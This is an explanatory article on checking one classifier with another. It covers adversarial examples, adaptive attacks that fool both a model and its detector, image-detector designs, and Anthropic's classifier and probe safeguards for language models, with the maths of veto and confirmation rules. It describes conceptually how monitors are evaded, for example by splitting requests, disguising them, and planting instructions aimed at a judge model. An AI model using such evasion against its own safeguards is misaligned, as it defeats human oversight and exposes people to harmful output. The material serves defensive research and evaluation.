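# Checking a classifier with a second classifier, and why some inputs evade both

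## What a checker is and what it is asked to stop

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example by labeling a photograph "dog" or "truck", or an e-mail spam or not spam. A checker is a classifier that examines what another model, the primary model, receives or returns, and can block it. Researchers proposed checkers for image recognition in the 2010s, and companies now run them around the language models behind chat services. Checkers are appealing because a second model with different training may be right where the first is wrong. But attackers choose their inputs, and a single input can get past both models.

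### From input to verdict

Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings (parameters) engineers fit to labelled examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the usual arrangement for images, in which the input is a grid of pixel values. The last layer produces one number per category, a function called softmax rescales these numbers so that they sum to 1, and the category with the largest number becomes the label. Their own network labels 99.4% of handwritten digits correctly.

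A checker has only two categories to separate, so it needs just one number, a score s(x) that runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for hostile. Training determines how the checker scores inputs, and people choose a threshold t. The system blocks x if s(x) > t and lets it through otherwise. The share of hostile inputs among those scoring 0.9 may not be nine in ten, although the score looks like a probability and designers often treat it as one.

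The system can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a case that it should have blocked but let through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it blocked. Lowering t reduces misses but adds false alarms, sometimes many. When Carlini and Wagner tried two early checkers on small colour photographs, catching 70% of the tampered images meant also rejecting 40% of the untouched ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are of each kind. Carlini and Wagner point out that a checker with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never blocks a harmless input, or entirely useless if its errors are mostly false alarms. They want researchers to report at least the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

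### Catching another classifier's errors

In one setting the primary model is a classifier, and the checker is meant to catch inputs that the primary model gets wrong. The main worry is adversarial examples, rather than ordinary mistakes. These are inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misjudges them, while a person would judge them as before. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave them this name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and a person could hardly see the difference. In one set, altered photographs of quite different things were all labelled "ostrich". A group led by Battista Biggio demonstrated similar attacks in the same year.

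Random noise fools a classifier much less often than deliberate changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could barely read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large made it wrong every time. So a network can pass many tests on noisy images and still be vulnerable to an attacker.

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated for each pixel value whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the network's error, and then moved every value by the same tiny step in the damaging direction:

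x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the network's error on the correct label, ∇ₓJ is the rate at which J changes with each pixel value, and ε is the step, set to 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the result, in which the network labels the altered panda "gibbon" although it looks like the clean one. No single pixel change matters, but a great many that push the error in the same direction add up. Researchers call the size of the whole change the distortion and usually measure it by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Theorists still study the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns convolutional networks, which image recognition has long relied on.

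Attempts to make networks label the altered images correctly mostly failed, and by 2017 several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small second network to an image classifier and trained it on equal numbers of ordinary and altered images to output the probability that an input had been altered. Such a checker only has to flag altered images, not label them correctly. A vehicle, for example, could then leave autonomous mode and call for a human. The detector worked well even though people cannot see the changes, and it also caught attacks similar to, or weaker than, the one in its training data. The approach depended on altered images carrying a trace that a second network could detect, and on attackers not removing that trace.

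### Judging what a language model receives and returns

In the other setting, the primary model generates text, and there is no correct label to protect. The harm may come from the model doing exactly what the user requested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One classifier examines the prompt. Another computes a new score at each token (a word or fragment of a word) of the answer and cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. The primary model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, so the classifiers are extra layers. The paper compares this arrangement to the "swiss-cheese" model in safety engineering, in which each slice has holes but the stack may not. Testing is needed to find out whether some inputs get through every layer.

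An attacker is no longer limited to small distortions and can rewrite a whole request, but the answer must still be useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two ways of disguising requests and answers reduced a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% under the two disguises. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers, who expect that attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

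In both settings, the arrangement fails through joint evasion, in which the primary model gets an input wrong (or, for a language model, answers when it should not) and the checker accepts the same input.

### What the attacker knows

How often joint evasion happens depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the checker. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three grades.

| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker has | How the attacker proceeds |
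|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the checker | The primary model only | Attacks the primary model and ignores the checker |
| Knows the checker's design | The type of checker and how its makers trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Trains a substitute, attacks that, and relies on the result to transfer (to work on the real checker too) |
| Knows the checker's parameters | The checker itself | Searches directly for an input that passes both models |

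A static attacker does not take the checker into account. An adaptive attacker knows of the checker, with either design knowledge or full knowledge, and adjusts the input to pass it. A checker that catches most static attacks can fail against adaptive ones. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a separate detection network that another team had proposed and tested it on handwritten digits. It caught 98% of the altered images from a static attack, but when they used its parameters to design the attack, every attempt succeeded.

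How much attacker knowledge a designer should assume is debatable. Metzen and colleagues remarked that full knowledge is a strong assumption because a checker's verdicts usually stay inside the system. That was fair for an image detector in 2017, but less so for a chat service, where users may see the verdicts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that users see a notice whenever a safety classifier causes their request to fall back to a less capable model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes the strict position, known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle, that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A checker's parameters don't fit that description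 well, because replacing them means retraining and every visible verdict reveals a little about them.

The same guide dismisses tests with unaware attackers. Carlini and Wagner had included such tests only to show that some detectors failed even against these attackers, and the guide reports that the two now regret not saying so explicitly. Much of the literature has taken the same strict approach. It labels attacks by the attacker's knowledge and access, from "white-box" (full knowledge and access) through "grey-box" and "black-box" to "no-box". *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that white-box tests have become the most common because the strongest attacks give the most accurate measure of a defence.

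### What to write down first

In security engineering, a threat model is a written description of the attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, nobody can refute the claim that a defence works, because no experiment would count against it. Comparing results also requires a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates when the threat models differ. A checker's threat model must state at least five things: the harm to stop, the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts, the feedback each attempt returns, and the tolerable rate of false alarms.

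Whether a checker succeeds depends on how the harm is defined. A malware scanner has to stop malicious files from passing as benign, and the reverse error may not matter to its security. The harm is harder to define for language models. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" method, meaning one that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody produced one, but participants did extract some harmful information, so the same results would count as a failure for a checker meant to prevent any such answer.

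The number of attempts matters because even a low miss rate per query can make a breach certain if an attacker keeps trying. Against one earlier system, Cunningham and colleagues' testers found 13 serious breaches in about 695,000 queries, or one per 53,000. Someone with a dozen tries would probably fail. But the testers worked towards these breaches rather than finding them by luck, and they estimated that the four most complete took 27 hours on average. Limiting queries and limiting hours are different protections, and the threat model should specify which of them the operator can enforce.

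Feedback determines how much an attacker learns per attempt. A system may return the score itself, only the verdict, or nothing. Some attacks need only the verdict, though Carlini and colleagues note that they take many more queries. The notices in Claude reveal the verdict each time, and Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, in its words "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". A system can return nothing if it blocks nothing. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes such a monitor, in which Claude writes an assessment of each conversation and the user never sees it. By Anthropic's figures, the monitor finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% figure leaves out harmful conversations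 that both the monitor and the classifier miss.

The operator decides how many false alarms to tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted that cautious safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges, the Fable safeguards cover more topics, and some of the triggers were correct. Anthropic's guide for developers describes the checks as "tuned first for robustness", which means blocking some benign technical work.

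Refusals affected some uses more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on one test of graduate-level science, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. By September Anthropic had retuned its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the successor, Fable 5.1, would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions. The false-alarm rate a developer tolerates can thus change within three months, and a miss rate measured before such a change may no longer hold.

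### A pair to calculate with

Suppose two imaginary classifiers, A and B, have fixed thresholds. Each misses 10% of hostile inputs and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones, so each lets through 100 of 1,000 hostile inputs and blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. All the hostile inputs in the measurement came from static attackers.

These rates don't determine the most important quantity, which is how many inputs evade both classifiers. A's 100 misses and B's 100 misses may be the same inputs or have none in common, so anywhere from 0 to 100 inputs could pass both. An adaptive attacker can also try to construct a new input, outside those 1,000, that both classifiers miss.

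## Choosing what the checker reads and how it is trained

Whether classifiers A and B miss the same inputs depends partly on their design. If both read the same pixels and learned from the same examples, they may well make the same mistakes. Each design also relies on an assumption about hostile inputs, such as that they resemble past attacks or look unlike ordinary data, and an attacker can try to violate it.

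### Learning from known attacks

The most direct design is to collect attacks and train a classifier to recognise them. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) altered a primary model's training images with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack behind the panda image. They then trained a separate network to tell the altered images from the originals. They tested this detector on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. On all three, it correctly classified at least 99% of clean images and practically all altered ones. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the primary model's accuracy from 83% to 15%.

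The detector failed on some attacks that differed from the one it was trained on. After training on CIFAR-10 images altered with a step of 0.03, it caught 99.97% of images altered with that step and every image altered with a larger one, but only 0.3% of those altered with a step of 0.01. It also did poorly against the saliency-map attack, which changes a few influential pixels instead of all of them. Training it on both attacks raised its accuracy above 99% on each. So this kind of detector needs to be trained on examples of each attack it is meant to recognise.

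Gong and colleagues also altered the images a second time to fool the detector, but it still caught them all. They used the same simple family of attacks both times, so a more thorough search might find alterations that fool it.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a theoretical reason to expect detection to work. A model learns approximately how the examples in each category are distributed. If adversarial examples followed that learned distribution, the model would label them correctly, so they must follow a different one, and a statistical test should reveal the difference. In most of their experiments, the test needed a batch of only 50 altered inputs to detect it. But the difference can be too small to measure. The test failed on digits altered to fool a decision tree (a model that classifies by a series of simple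 conditions), where the attack changed only one pixel on average.

A test on batches also can't identify which input is hostile. To flag individual inputs, Grosse and colleagues retrained the primary model with an extra "outlier" category, using two parts ordinary data to one part altered data. They then ran new attacks against the retrained model. On handwritten digits, it put 99.9% of images altered by the sign method and 84% of those altered by the saliency-map method in the outlier category. Its accuracy on ordinary digits dropped from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

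The extra category caught none of the saliency-map attacks on a model that had to spot malware in a collection of Android apps. The attack had to change 5.8 of an app's 955 features on average, up from 2.3. The researchers count this as a 150% increase in the attacker's effort, but an attacker who can make that many changes still gets the malware through.

Metzen and colleagues had their detector read the primary model's activations instead, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They tried five attachment points in a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. A middle layer worked best for most attacks, because at that depth the network has extracted abstract features but still retains their positions in the image. The attacks were the sign method, an iterative version of it with smaller steps, and DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest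 boundary with another category.

Half the test images were original and half were altered, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% against every attack that cut the primary model's accuracy to below 30%, and above 90% against those that cut it to below 10%. On larger photographs, from ten ImageNet categories, it scored at least 85% with one exception. A detector trained on a faint version of the iterative attack did no better than guessing. One trained on a stronger version detected the faint version with 78% accuracy, which shows that the faint attack left a detectable trace that the first detector had not learned to recognise.

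Many different changes to an image can fool a network. Metzen and colleagues concluded that the attacks they tested choose among these changes in a regular way, and that a detector's success on a new attack depends mainly on whether different attacks choose consistently. An attacker who knows about the detector has every reason to choose differently. They built such an attack themselves, which raises a weighted sum of two errors:

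(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

J_cls is the primary model's error on the correct label, J_det is the detector's error on the correct answer "altered", and σ sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing, while the primary model labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly.

They trained the detector against this attack. The attack altered about half the images in each training batch, using a random σ and the detector's current parameters, so the detector kept training on attacks against its latest version. Its accuracy then stayed above 70% for every σ. This was a clear improvement, but at 70% accuracy on equal numbers of original and altered images, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate average 30%. Carlini and Wagner later tested ten schemes, including the detectors from Grosse's and Metzen's groups, and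 evaded both detectors.

### Recognising unfamiliar activations

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, in *SafetyNet*, also read the primary model's activations, but they designed their detector to be hard to attack. Their hypothesis was that adversarial examples produce patterns in the late layers that natural images don't produce. The detector rounds each activation in a late layer to one of two or four levels, which turns the whole pattern into a code c. It then compares this code with stored ones by means of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier:

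f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Each cᵢ is a stored code, yᵢ records whether it came from a natural or an altered image, αᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. The parameter σ sets how close the new code must be to a stored one for the stored one to count.

Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the output. With a small σ, f hardly changes unless the new code is already very close to a stored one, and rounding removes many small changes, so the attacker gets little indication of how to change the input. Inputs that pass can still exist, but the attacker is less likely to find them, and the protection comes from that difficulty.

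Lu and colleagues tested the sign method, iterative attacks and DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet. SafetyNet did about as well as Metzen's detector on attacks that both were trained on. It did better on unfamiliar attacks, probably because rounding removes subtle detail that would otherwise interfere with detection. DeepFool was the hardest to detect on ImageNet, where the many categories give it more nearby errors to exploit.

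They also attacked the primary model and the detector together, in a program that judges whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. Without an attack, 9.7% of fake scenes passed as real. An attack with full access to SafetyNet raised this to 16.3%, compared with 26.3% for a detector of Metzen's type. Even without an attack, SafetyNet rejected 9.4% of genuine scenes, which would be far too many for most services.

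Adding another detector on a neighbouring layer made little difference. Each detector alone flagged about 89% of the altered fakes, and at least one of the two flagged 90.4%. Neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so the two detectors mostly caught the same images.

### Measuring the distance from ordinary data

A detector that learns from attacks depends on which attacks its makers happened to have. *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes MagNet, a system that learns from ordinary images alone. It uses an autoencoder, a network that engineers train to reproduce its own input after reducing it to a simpler internal form. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits copies digits well and copies other images badly. The copying error therefore serves as a measure of distance from ordinary data:

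E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

Here ae(x) is the autoencoder's copy of x, and MagNet rejects x if E(x) exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold doesn't require attacks either. For handwritten digits, the researchers chose it so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of a set of ordinary images.

The design assumes that ordinary images fill only a small region of the space of possible images, and that adversarial examples lie outside it. Images just outside the region are hard to detect because the autoencoder copies them with little error. MagNet therefore passes the autoencoder's copy to the primary model instead of the original, since copying often removes a faint alteration. For CIFAR-10, it also compares the primary model's outputs for the original and the copy. Heavily altered images are easy to reject and lightly altered ones are easy to repair, but both methods are weaker on images in between.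 On CIFAR-10, performance dipped in this middle range but stayed above 80%.

The researchers tried ten attack settings based on four methods: the sign method, its iterative version, DeepFool, and Carlini's attack, which searches for the smallest change that will fool the model. They counted an altered image as handled if MagNet rejected it or got the primary model to label it correctly. On digits, MagNet handled over 99% of the images in nine settings and 92% in the tenth. On CIFAR-10, the results ranged from 76% to 100%. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, which the researchers call a small reduction, although it means nearly four more failures per hundred photographs.

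In all these tests the attacker did not know MagNet's parameters. When the researchers used the parameters to attack the autoencoder that repairs images, every attempt succeeded. They then trained several different autoencoders and had the system pick one at random, which brought accuracy back up to 80% against an attacker who knew the design but not the parameters.

### Comparing verdicts on simplified copies

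Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, dispensed with the second network. Their system simplifies the image, for example by allowing fewer shades per pixel, and runs the primary model on both versions. It then compares the two lists of softmax outputs, g(x) and g(x_squeezed):

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The score adds up the absolute differences between the model's outputs for the original and the copy over all categories. It is 0 if the outputs are identical and 2 if the model gives one category a probability of 1 for the original and a different category a probability of 1 for the copy. The system rejects the image when the score exceeds a threshold.

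Checking an image against a simplified copy assumes that a false label depends on fine detail, which simplification destroys, while the correct label of an ordinary image survives. Suppose the images are handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the system rounds each pixel to pure black or white. Shifting a pixel by 0.3 then has no effect on the copy if the pixel's original value was below 0.2 or above 0.8. Large changes to a few pixels survive rounding, but median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, is better at removing them. Since an operator doesn't know which attack to expect, Xu and colleagues ran several simplifications and used the highest score, which risks more false alarms.

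They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary training images exceeded it, and tested eleven static attacks. The best combinations detected 98% of successful attacks on digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the combination caught at least 98% of the examples from every version of Carlini's attack, but only 55% from the iterative attack. The sign method, the simplest attack, got past the detector most often, with only 21% of its examples caught. This is probably because more careful attacks make smaller changes, which simplification easily removes.

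Feature squeezing needs hardly any training, but the primary model has to run several times on each input. Xu and colleagues left its resistance to adaptive attackers for further study. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that existing attacks evaded it at stronger settings, with little visible change to the image.

### Rules, guard models and judges for text

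A harmful request in plain English contains no signs of tampering, so a checker for a language model has to judge what the text means and what someone could do with it.

The simplest checkers are rules that engineers write by hand, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a ban on unusual encodings, and they take almost no computation to run. They work well when hostile inputs must break a clear formal requirement. In the Android data of Grosse and colleagues, for instance, every feature was either 0 or 1, but the sign method produced values in between, so a simple validity check would have caught the altered inputs. Natural language has few such requirements. A list of forbidden words misses a harmful request that avoids them, and it blocks a nurse or novelist who uses them innocently.

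A guard model is a language model trained further to return a safety score instead of an answer. It can take context into account, but it needs many labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Like Gong's image detector, it also relies on attacks being similar enough to its training examples.

A language model can also act as a judge without special training. The operator gives it written instructions and the text to assess, and can change the policy by editing the instructions. The Claude-based monitor described earlier works roughly this way. Each verdict requires running a general-purpose model, so a large judge is expensive to use on live traffic. An attacker can also put instructions in the text to influence the judge's verdict.

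In Anthropic's tests, one model wrote a rubric, a list of points that a useful answer to a forbidden question would contain, and further model calls judged how many of those points an answer covered. Sharma and colleagues instructed the judge to consider whether keywords appeared in the right context, whether the answer showed technical understanding and whether it offered concrete steps. A word list can only find the keywords. However, this judge had an advantage over a live checker because the testers knew the forbidden questions in advance and could prepare a rubric for each.

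### Anthropic's classifiers, from prompt to whole exchange

Constitutional Classifiers are guard models named for how Anthropic produces their training data. Its researchers write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed and forbidden, and language models generate examples of both. When the rules change, the researchers can generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. All of the following figures come from Anthropic's own tests of the systems it built.

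According to the figures Cunningham and colleagues quote, the 2025 system's separate input and output classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which they say limited its use. The output classifier read the answer without the question, so it could miss some answers that seem harmless until one knows what the user asked. An attacker could also get past the input classifier by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces that became recognisable only when the primary model put them together.

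The first change was to replace the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in the context of that prompt as the model generates it. The exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, trained in the same way as the earlier input classifier. It took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair because a larger model now had to read every answer.

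To compare the systems, testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about the same kinds of weapons as in the 2025 tests. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found two breaches of the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for the older pair (13 in 695,000). One of the two got answers to all eight questions and took 100 hours to discover.

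Two breaches are very few to base a comparison on. Even if both systems were equally strong, there would be about a one in four chance that two or fewer of the 15 breaches were of the exchange classifier, given its share of the queries. The stronger argument for the exchange classifier is that it reads the question and answer together, which the older pair could not do.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the expensive checker

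The next system reduced the computation needed by using two stages. A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so Cunningham and colleagues could set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets. The threshold has to be low because an attack that the first stage lets through never reaches the second.

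About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first-stage model cost a third as much per exchange as the second-stage model, but it ran on every exchange and so accounted for 77% of the total cost. The first stage is therefore the best place to look for further savings. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline would have cut costs by a factor of 3 without the first stage, so the two-stage arrangement contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

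Testers found five serious breaches in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as with the exchange classifier, although the questions and rewards had changed between the rounds. None of the five methods got the model to answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found methods that worked across the questions. A reward programme gives only a lower bound on what skilled attackers can achieve.

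### Reading the language model's own activations

The last change was to add linear probes. Like Metzen's detector, a probe reads activations, but it is far simpler. At each token t of the answer it computes

p_t = sigmoid(W · ψ_t + b)

where ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The primary model has already computed the activations in order to write its answer, so the probe adds only one weighted sum per token.

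The probe works only if harmful content shows up in the activations in a way that a weighted sum can pick out. This may hold even for disguised requests. To give a useful answer, the primary model has to work out what the request means, and its activations may reflect that meaning even when the wording hides it.

A probe's formula is simple, but training one is harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token. The opening words of a harmful answer are often harmless. Cunningham and colleagues used a training method that concentrates on the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one token with an unusually high score couldn't get a whole answer flagged. Both measures proved crucial when they tested variants.

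On a fixed set of attacks, the probes did about as well as small guard models, with negligible compute. The probes and guard models seemed to pick up different signals, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Because the attacks didn't adapt, the test doesn't show whether this advantage would hold against an attacker who targets both.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on the company's main family of language models, traces probes back to a technique for diagnosing what information a network's layers contain. Researchers have since used probes to detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. Some newer probes replace the plain weighted sum with attention, the mechanism by which language models relate distant tokens to each other. All probes require access to the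 primary model's internal state, which a company that rents a model through an online interface usually doesn't have. A probe trained for one model also won't normally work on another.

Anthropic's production design uses a probe as the first stage, and a probe together with a guard model as the second. The design uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. If the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than a system that added 23% to the total, it added about 35%, and the production design adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough, because the 23% comes from an earlier paper and may refer to a somewhat different system.

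The flag rate of 0.05% given earlier comes from a shadow deployment of this design, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking anything. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would, and serious breaches were rarer than with any earlier system.

### What each design adds and costs

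Few of these checkers receive information that the primary model lacks. An output classifier receives less, because it doesn't read the prompt. Most of the checkers differ from the primary model in their training examples or in the question they answer.

| Design | What it has that the primary model lacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on known attacks | Labelled examples of altered inputs | A collection of attacks, and new training for each new kind |
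| SafetyNet | Stored activation codes from natural and altered images | False alarms, at 9.4% of genuine scenes in one application |
| MagNet | A copy of the input from a network that knows only ordinary data | Extra networks to run, and 3.8 points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
| Feature squeezing | The primary model's verdicts on simplified copies | Several runs of the primary model per input, and about 5% false alarms |
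| Fixed rules | An explicit list of what to block | Almost no computing, but constant upkeep and easy evasion by rewording |
| Input classifier | Training on harmful and harmless requests | A guard-model run on every prompt, with no view of the answer |
| Output classifier | Training on harmful and harmless answers | A guard-model run on every answer, with no view of the prompt |
| Exchange classifier | Training to judge the answer in the light of the prompt | About 50% more computing than the separate input and output classifiers |
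| Two-stage arrangement | A second opinion on suspicious exchanges | A small model on all traffic and a larger one on about 10% |
| Linear probe | Labels that link activations to harm | Negligible computing, but access to the model's internals and new training for each model |
| Language model as judge | Written instructions on what to look for | A general-purpose model run for each verdict |

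## Calculating what a second classifier adds and what it costs

A second classifier can either reject inputs that the first one let through or confirm a rejection before it takes effect. Under the veto rule, the system blocks an input if any classifier flags it, so an attack has to get past all of them. Under the confirmation rule, the system blocks an input only if every classifier flags it, so an attack has to get past just one. Adding a classifier under the confirmation rule can therefore make the system less secure.

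### The veto rule and the confirmation rule

Classifiers A and B each miss 10% of hostile inputs and raise false alarms on 2% of harmless ones. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by A makes an error by B neither more nor less likely. The probability that both err on the same input is then the product of their individual error probabilities.

Under the veto rule, a hostile input gets through only if both classifiers miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. A harmless input gets through only if both accept it, which happens in 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of cases, so the false-alarm rate rises to 3.96%. Under the confirmation rule, the pair stops a hostile input only if both classifiers catch it, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The pair misses the other 19%, nearly twice the 10% that A misses alone, while the false-alarm rate falls to 0.02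 × 0.02 = 0.04%.

Anthropic has used both rules. Its separate input and output classifiers formed a veto, since either could stop an exchange. Its later two-stage arrangement is a confirmation rule, because the larger classifier checks only what the small one has flagged. That works if the small classifier rarely misses anything. Suppose lowering A's threshold makes it miss 1% of hostile inputs but flag 10% of harmless ones. With B to confirm, the pair misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 10.9% of hostile inputs and raises false alarms on 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of harmless ones. Compared with B alone, the pair has almost the same miss rate and a tenth as many false alarms, and B runs on only about a tenth of the traffic.

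Lowering A's threshold would also reduce misses, so a fair comparison keeps the false-alarm rate fixed. To stay near 2% under the veto rule, A and B would each have to flag only about 1% of harmless inputs. If the stricter thresholds raised each one's miss rate to 15%, the pair would miss 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, compared with 10% for A alone at the same false-alarm rate. This is still a large gain, but it depends on the errors being independent.

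### What a flag means when attacks are rare

The share of blocked inputs that were hostile depends on both the error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are hostile. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, a million inputs contain 100 attacks.

| System | Attacks blocked | Harmless inputs blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | about 20,000 | 1 in 223 |
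| A and B, veto rule | 99 | about 39,600 | 1 in 400 |
| A and B, confirmation rule | 81 | about 400 | 1 in 6 |

Adding B as a veto stops nine more attacks and blocks about 19,600 more harmless inputs, or roughly 2,200 for each extra attack stopped. An operator might accept that many false positives to keep someone from building a weapon, but is unlikely to do so to stop spam. If people review every block and spend a minute on each, they will need about 660 hours per million inputs under the veto rule and eight hours under the confirmation rule.

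Laboratory tests can hide this problem because they usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. If half the test inputs are hostile, as in the tests of Metzen's detector, 96% of the veto pair's flags are correct. If only 1 input in 100 is hostile, about 20% of the pair's flags are correct, even though its error rates are the same.

A very low flag rate doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct. Anthropic's production design flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 5 exchanges in 10,000. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were hostile, at most one flag in five could be correct.

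### When the same inputs fool both

The 1% miss rate under the veto rule assumes that A's misses and B's misses overlap only by chance. The error correlation r measures how far they depart from that. Record each classifier's result on a hostile input as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula comes from solving the definition of correlation for P(both miss). The correlation r is the covariance of the two results divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is P(both miss) − p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 result is √(p(1 − p)).

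For A and B, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09r. At r = 0.5 it is 5.5%, halfway between A's 10% and the 1% you get by multiplying the two miss rates. The next table assumes the same correlation for misses and for false alarms, though in practice they can differ.

| Error correlation | Veto: misses | Veto: false alarms | Confirmation: misses | Confirmation: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.96% | 19% | 0.04% |
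| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.98% | 14.5% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

Correlation between the classifiers' errors makes both rules perform more like a single classifier, which reduces each rule's benefit and its drawback. Under the confirmation rule, for example, correlated misses help, but harmless inputs that look hostile to both classifiers reduce the rule's benefit.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give the formula for safeguards around language models in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and point out that a positive correlation shrinks the gain without removing it. If A misses 100 of 1,000 hostile inputs, B catches 90 of those 100 when the errors are independent and 45 when r = 0.5. The gain is smaller at a fixed false-alarm rate. With the stricter thresholds, each classifier misses 15% of hostile inputs and the pair misses 8.6% at r = 0.5, which is hardly better than the 10% that A misses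 alone at its original threshold.

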